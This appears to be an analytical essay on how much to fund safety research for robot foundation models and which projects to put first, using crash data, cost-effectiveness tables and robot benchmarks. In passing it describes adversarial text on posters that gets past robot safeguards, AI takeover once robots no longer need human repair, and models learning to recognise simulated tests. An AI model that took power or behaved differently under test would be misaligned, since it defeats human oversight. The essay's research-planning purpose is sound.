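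Self-driving cars have a much larger record of public use. Their goals are also narrower than a household robot's, mainly avoiding collisions and obeying traffic rules. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published analyses showing that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

This evidence concerns harm itself, but it comes from Waymo and depends on choosing a fair group of human drivers for comparison. It also reflects everything the company does, including its sensors, software and choice of where to drive, so nobody can tell from it how many crashes a given amount of safety research prevented.

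Years of heavy investment haven't fully solved the problem. In 2025 Waymo issued a recall to correct its software after some of its cars ran into gates and chains. The Physical AI Safety Institute cites a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 and food-delivery robots that shattered two Chicago bus shelters within a week in 2026.

Waymo's recall is consistent with its crash record. A car can be much safer than a human driver on ordinary streets and still fail to recognise a chain across a driveway, and an average over many miles reveals little about rare situations. Household robots will face more of these situations because homes have nothing like lane markings and traffic lights.

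To produce evidence like Waymo's, a robot company would have to count injuries per hour of use and compare them with the injuries people suffer doing the same chores themselves. The hospital reports behind the ASIMOV benchmark could supply some of the data on people, since they record burns from flat irons and fingers cut while cleaning kitchen tongs. The data on robots will have to come from much more use than the 15 or 50 trials in these studies, in homes the researchers didn't arrange.

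## Deciding how much physical AI safety work to fund and which projects come first

In its case for funding, the Physical AI Safety Institute notes that companies had raised over $18.7 billion by mid-2026 to develop robot foundation models and humanoid robots. To its knowledge, dedicated funding for the safety of those models "rounds to zero", and no other part of frontier AI has a gap this wide. The institute also expects newcomers to get publishable results within one research cycle, so new money could be useful almost immediately.

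The comparison is good evidence that the field is neglected, but a funder can't use it to decide how much to spend. The $18.7 billion includes about $10.8 billion raised by humanoid companies, which have to pay for robot bodies as well as models. Even $10 million a year of safety research would be only about 0.05% of the total. The ratio also doesn't measure how dangerous the robots are.

The institute also argues, more speculatively, that general AI may end up resembling an RFM, because robots have to learn from little data and without making many mistakes. In that case, nearly all safety researchers are studying the wrong kind of system, and work on RFMs is a hedge against that possibility.

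The people making this case are founding an organisation to do the work and asking for donations, and one of their three existence proofs is their own paper. This is a reason to look for evidence from other people, though it doesn't make them wrong. An outside test of their steering method had mixed results. Their funding estimate is harder to check, because a search for dedicated funding might miss companies' internal safety work.

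### Training researchers instead of running a laboratory

The institute plans 12-week fellowships that give researchers a stipend, mentors, computing power and access to robots. The fellowships follow the model of MATS, a programme that has helped hundreds of people enter AI safety research. The institute also plans two workshops a year and, from 2027, a free online course.

The institute decided against hiring its own team because five good researchers would probably have done strong work elsewhere. It would rather train thirty people a year and place them in companies, universities and AI labs. Thirty fellows working for 12 weeks do about seven years of research in total, compared with five years from five full-time staff working for a year, though the fellows are less experienced. If ten of the fellows stayed in the field for three years, and would otherwise have worked on making robots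 more capable, the programme would add another 30 years of research.

However, those ten people will need jobs after the fellowship. If funding for RFM safety really is close to zero, many of the available posts will be at companies that want better robots. A funder who backs the fellowship should therefore set aside money for its graduates, or at least find out who will employ them.

### Scoring two versions of the problem

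The scales that 80,000 Hours uses can show roughly what the work is worth. The first problem here is making general-purpose robots safe worldwide. The second is much narrower: detecting unsafe behaviour in one class of robot model, the VLAs that run household robots, before anyone deploys them. Nobody has measured the inputs, so these are invented:

- **Harm:** Once general-purpose robots are common, they do $100 billion of harm a year. Household robots run by VLAs account for $1 billion of it.
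- **Spending:** The world spends $10 million a year on RFM safety, including $1 million on detecting unsafe behaviour in this class of model.
- **Share solved, broad problem:** Doubling the $10 million would prevent 0.1% of the harm.
- **Share solved, narrow problem:** Detection could reach only 30% of the harm, because some faults appear after deployment and some developers will ignore a warning. Doubling the $1 million would solve 10% of that part, or 3% of the whole.

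The scores are in brackets. A total of 20 means an extra dollar does $100 of good, counting one year of benefit, and a difference of two points changes that amount by a factor of ten.

| Problem | Harm per year | Current spending | Share solved by a doubling | Total score | Good per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe general-purpose robots worldwide | $100 billion (8) | $10 million (8) | 0.1% (2) | 18 | $10 |
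| Detecting unsafe behaviour in one class of model | $1 billion (4) | $1 million (10) | 3% (5) | 19 | $30 |

The narrow problem scores higher, as narrow problems usually do, but only by one point. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem ranks above another only when the gap is at least four points, a factor of 100. The two problems don't really compete for funding anyway, since all money spent on detection also goes toward safe robots.

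The estimate of harm could change the result more than any other input. 80,000 Hours gives the same score, 10, to $1 trillion of economic output a year and to a one-in-10,000 reduction in the risk of human extinction. A funder who thinks unsafe robots add that much risk should raise the broad problem's score from 18 to 20, and its value from $10 to $100 per dollar. But the funder then has to re-estimate what share of the problem the research would solve, because a method that stops a robot from scalding someone may do nothing about an army of robots.

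### Counting the safety work that already exists

Carmakers, factories and regulators already spend heavily on protecting people from machines. If that comes to $10 billion a year, an assessor might conclude that robot safety isn't neglected. The next table shows the effect of changing only the spending figure, and of changing the definition of the problem as well.

| Problem | Harm per year | Current spending | Share solved by a doubling | Total score | Good per extra dollar |
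|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose robots, with spending on all robots and vehicles | $100 billion (8) | $10 billion (2) | 0.1% (2) | 12 | $0.01 |
| All robots and vehicles, with spending on all of them | $1 trillion (10) | $10 billion (2) | 1% (4) | 16 | $1 |

The one-cent figure is wrong because it counts spending on brakes and crash tests but not the injuries they prevent, and because it assumes that another $10 billion would achieve no more than another $10 million. The $1 figure is at least consistent, because all three inputs describe the same problem. But it averages over everything from seat belts to robot models, so it isn't much help to someone who can choose to fund only the models.

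The relevant figure is how much of the $10 billion addresses the narrower problem. The 2026 forum post *open questions in physical ai safety* contends that existing work focuses on the wrong layer, because it stops a robot from bumping into people but doesn't safeguard the model's decisions. If that is right, almost none of the money addresses the narrower problem.

Even if only 1% of the $10 billion is relevant, total spending on the problem is $110 million, and another $10 million is an increase of only 9%. If returns are logarithmic and it takes a doubling of the whole $110 million to solve 0.1% of the problem, the extra money does about $1.25 of good per dollar instead of $10. Anyone estimating the 0.1% therefore has to specify which budget they assume is doubled.

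### General models that can control robots

The most obvious objection is that robots are only as dangerous as the models that run them, so research on language models will make robots safe too. In mid-2026 the institute could reply that developers weren't using language models to control robots directly because the models did it badly, but that reply is now out of date.

In a simulated test by Nvidia, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 74.8% of manipulation attempts with no extra training on robot data, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). The best specialised model on the leaderboard scored 51%. OpenAI has since closed its robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group. Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026) quotes the company explaining the move by saying that general models had proved directly applicable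 to robots.

This also weakens the institute's argument for a hedge. So far, models built for language and code have been applied to robotics, but RFMs haven't become general intelligences.

General models are still poor at controlling robots. In November the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had nine of them control a simulated humanoid, with a separate program to keep it balanced. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. Across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models got a total of five dishes into the rack. In another test that month, Robots' Last Exam, nine models were given 16 complete jobs to do in places like cafés and warehouses. None finished any job when it had to control a realistic robot body, according to the Vietnamese article *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*.

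Speed and cost are obstacles too. In Nvidia's test, the most successful way of running Astra cost about $36 per completed task. A simpler way cost about $2, but the model took an average of 18.6 seconds to decide on each step, whereas specialised models took milliseconds. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, therefore still expects robots to need small models that run on board without an internet connection.

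A likely arrangement is a large general model that plans and a small local one that moves the arm. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports a July test in which the pair did worse overall than the small model alone. Older general models undid most of the small model's success, while the best recent ones preserved most of it and helped with tasks it couldn't do alone. In this arrangement, language-model safety work would cover the planner much better than the model that moves the arm. The institute points out that local models are also easier to tamper with, because the owner has the hardware and the developer can't screen each request on a server.

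In another experiment relevant to the objection, Artificial Analysis told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine broke it at least once, including GPT-6.2 Astra. This could be clumsiness more than carelessness, since all the models had trouble gripping things. Either way, training a model to be careful in conversation had not been enough to prevent the breakage.

The objection does reduce the value of the work. If general models end up running half of all robots, and chatbot safety research that others pay for prevents half of the harm those robots would do, the $100 billion problem shrinks to $75 billion. The narrow project is at greater risk because it studies a single class of model, VLAs, which developers might abandon. A 40% chance that they do so before the results are ready would cut the project's value from $30 to $18 per dollar spent.

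### What companies will pay for

Robot companies have their own reasons to invest in safety. FORT Robotics (2026), which sells safety systems for autonomous machines, calls safety "the precondition for scale". In June it joined an Nvidia programme that uses cameras around a warehouse to help robots adjust to the people near them. People who want more safety research sometimes make the same point. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes humanoids working in care homes in 2036 and warns that this will "remain a fiction" without robotics safety. If that's true, anyone hoping to sell care robots has a strong reason to pay for the research.

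The institute accepts part of this, which is why it leaves ordinary breakages to manufacturers. It doubts that companies will deal with the rest, because software can change after the sale, liability is unclear, and chatbot companies didn't prevent many of the harms linked to their products. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) think safety could become a selling point, as privacy has for Apple, but expect competition to push companies the other way. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson cite the factories of 1830s Britain, where many workers lost fingers and hands.

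Customers will notice if a robot knocks over a worker, and FORT's cameras address such accidents. Customers are much less likely to notice that a stranger could take control of the robot, or that it records the neighbours. A philanthropist should concentrate on harms that buyers can't see or that fall on other people. Research can also help by making safety methods cheap, since, as the institute says, companies will then adopt them more readily.

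### Automated research and slow hardware

Another objection is that AI on computers will soon do robotics research by itself, so people should make that AI safe and let it handle the robots. The institute answers that capable robots could arrive first.

Current models are already speeding up the work. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* predicts that roboticists will use Astra to create simulated environments and training data. But faster capabilities research also leaves less time for safety. Alt and colleagues also expect a transition in which robots gain abilities one after another, while people can still influence the result. They don't see robotics as a single problem that a superintelligence will solve one day.

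Automation will do little to speed up work that depends on homes, hardware and manufacturers' permission, so funders should fund that work first.

Hardware is also the main reason to doubt that progress will be quick. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a Fauna Robotics robot that walked well on almost every surface but had trouble on one high-friction carpet. The company responded by buying many carpets. Simulation avoids some of the expense, but Alt and colleagues expect models to learn to recognise simulated tests, as chatbots recognise written ones. Many dangerous situations are also unethical to stage with real people.

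Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment that gives an idea of the cost. The company Robocurve had Astra use real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, Astra succeeded in five of ten attempts, typically taking 16.6 minutes and costing $164 in AI processing. After changes to the control software, the same model succeeded in all ten, taking about four minutes and costing $13.

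To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a team needs about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. At the original speed and price, those attempts would take 830 hours and cost $490,000. With the better controls, they would take 200 hours and cost $38,000, plus the wages of whoever resets the bottles. Testing is still a real obstacle, but ordinary engineering can make it faster and less expensive, so a funder might get more from paying for shared test equipment than for another paper.

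### How large a budget

The broad problem's invented figures also give a budget. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar does

0.1% × $100 billion / (0.69 × $10 million) = $14

of good. This is more than the $10 in the table, which was an average over a whole doubling. Two of the objections bring it down. Chatbot safety research shrinks the problem to $75 billion, and companies might produce half of the same results soon anyway. Together they leave 37.5% of the original value, or about $5 for the next dollar. The hardware objection needs no further cut as long as the 0.1% already allows for the price of robots.

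A funder whose best alternative does $10 of good per dollar should then add nothing. But if the harm were $1 trillion a year instead of $100 billion, the next dollar would do $54 of good, and total spending should rise from $10 million to $54 million a year, where the return falls to $10.

A funder who thinks the two harm estimates are equally likely should use their average, $550 billion. That supports spending a total of about $30 million a year, $20 million more than now. At $200,000 per researcher, the extra money would employ 100 people. That is more than three years' worth of the institute's fellows, so funding would have to grow gradually.

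It would also be worth finding out which figure is closer, because the right increase is either $44 million a year or nothing.

### Forecasting, red-teaming and regulation

Coefficient Giving, the funder whose criteria the institute cites, is inviting people to apply for funding to answer questions of this kind. The invitation accompanies *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note in its "Blind Spots" series on neglected areas of AI safety. The note raises the questions of how fast robotics is advancing, when machines could keep themselves running without people, and what a robot army would technically require. An AI system that seized power while it still needed people to repair its hardware would endanger itself, so capable robots would remove an important safeguard.

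The note cites the research group Epoch AI's finding that the largest robot-manipulation models use only about 1% as much computing power for training as frontier models in other fields. Coefficient Giving infers that a shortage of data is holding robotics back, and that this could change quickly as companies deploy more robots. It thinks that good technical research on robots' abilities already exists, but that almost nobody is asking what the findings mean for catastrophic risk.

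Coefficient Giving agrees with the institute that robots deserve more attention, but most of its questions are about how large the danger is and when it will come. Only a few, such as how shutdown works on a robot and how bad a cyberattack on a fleet could be, overlap with the institute's research plans. The note is not an endorsement of funding work to interpret VLAs.

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a laboratory called Convergent Robotics, call the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers don't yet fully know which questions to ask. This is in some tension with the institute's claim that useful directions are easy to identify, although they say they agree with its arguments. Both claims can be true, because a team can make progress on a question that later turns out to matter little.

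Their remedy is red-teaming, which means trying to make robot models do dangerous things, on real hardware and in scenarios based on specific threats. They also intend to work with robot manufacturers so that companies adopt the fixes. Red-teaming suits a field where researchers are unsure which questions to ask, because a successful attack shows at least one thing that needs fixing. It is less useful for the slow, system-wide dangers that also worry Alt and colleagues, such as people losing the skills to run a factory.

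They say that if strong physical skills emerged in a model trained only on text, they would no longer think advanced robot models need their own safety methods, though they would still want ways to monitor what robots do. Astra is a step in that direction, since it controls robots without training on robot data. But it doesn't meet their condition, because it has learned from more than text and still struggles with precise movements.

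Perlo and colleagues concentrate on law. They compared American, British and European rules and found partial protection against physical harm and privacy violations, but very little against job losses or concentrated power. They recommend that governments require safety tests and certificates before deployment, settle who is liable when an autonomous robot injures someone, and plan for mass unemployment. They also recommend that robots carry "black boxes" that record what happened before an accident. The EU's current rules on such records conflict, because its machinery regulation requires companies to keep them for a year and its AI Act for at least six months.

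Only governance can deal with some of the risks. Owners could still use perfectly reliable robots to put a million people out of work or to replace soldiers who would have refused an order. The institute agrees, and considers research on governing robots very neglected too.

Regulation and technical work also depend on each other. A government can't require certification of robot models without a way to test them, and Perlo and colleagues note that few good tests exist. Regulation can also make a new test more valuable. A developer who has a 30% chance of adopting the test voluntarily might have a 90% chance if the law required one, which would triple the value of inventing it.

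Hyperdimensional's *A Cascade of Conscientiousness* announces a project at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, based on the view that existing laws are the main obstacle to useful robots. The project is also meant to develop policy on liability and cybersecurity, so clearer liability may be the part of Perlo and colleagues' programme that supporters and opponents of more rules can most easily agree on.

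### Ranking the five research streams

The institute suggests five streams for its first fellows. The table ranks them by whether the approach has produced a first result, how much harm it could address and how much it costs. The ranking is a fairly tentative judgement based on the evidence so far.

| Order | Stream | First result | Harm it could reach | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitoring robots while they work | A safety filter that reduced spills on a real arm | Accidents, misuse and misaligned goals, in many kinds of model | Moderate |
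| 2 | Finding attacks on robot models | Successful attacks on real robots | Mainly deliberate misuse | Low |
| 3 | Interpreting robot models | Steering of real arms | A little of several risks, in models that researchers can open up | Low |
| 4 | Securing fleets of robots | Established methods from computer security, little tested on RFMs | Hijacking of many robots at once | Moderate, and needs manufacturers' help |
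| 5 | Checking that safety in simulation carries over to hardware | None among the institute's examples | Little directly, though other streams rely on it | High |

Monitoring comes first because it can work without an explanation of why a robot is about to do something dangerous, and because it could still work after a switch from VLAs to general models. It would rank lower if monitors raised too many false alarms. If one action in 100,000 is dangerous, a monitor that catches 90% of dangerous actions but also stops 0.1% of safe ones will interrupt the robot about 110 times for every danger it catches, and most owners will switch it off. Alt and colleagues warn that monitors must also become much more efficient to keep up with a moving robot.

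Looking for attacks costs little, and researchers keep finding them. Alt and colleagues describe trials where text printed on posters and bags got past robots' safety mechanisms, even when the lighting and viewing angle changed. Efforts to defend against attacks have been much less successful, so this stream of work should rank second, mainly because of what it teaches us about the danger. If a defence held up for a year against people paid to break it, there would be a strong case for ranking this stream first.

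Interpretability has produced more results than any other stream, and it is the founders' speciality. It comes third because VLAs seem to memorise so much, and can recognise something without acting on it. It should move to the top if a monitor that reads a model's internal signals gives earlier warnings than one that watches only the camera and the arm, and if that holds for several designs. Comparing the two monitors would be a good early experiment, since it needs only existing models and a simulator.

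Fleet security could matter more than any other project on the list once millions of homes have robots, because a single corrupted update could reach all of them. For now there are few fleets to attack, and established security firms can do much of the work. A funder should put fleet security first if an audit finds that an outsider could take over a widely sold robot through its update system.

Work on simulation comes last because each test has to be run twice, once on a computer and once on a robot. But a funder should still support some of it, and a cheap way to do so is to require every grant for simulated research to include a few dozen repeats on real hardware. If attacks or monitors behave quite differently in those repeats, the simulation work should come first, because most of the cheap results in the other streams would be unreliable.
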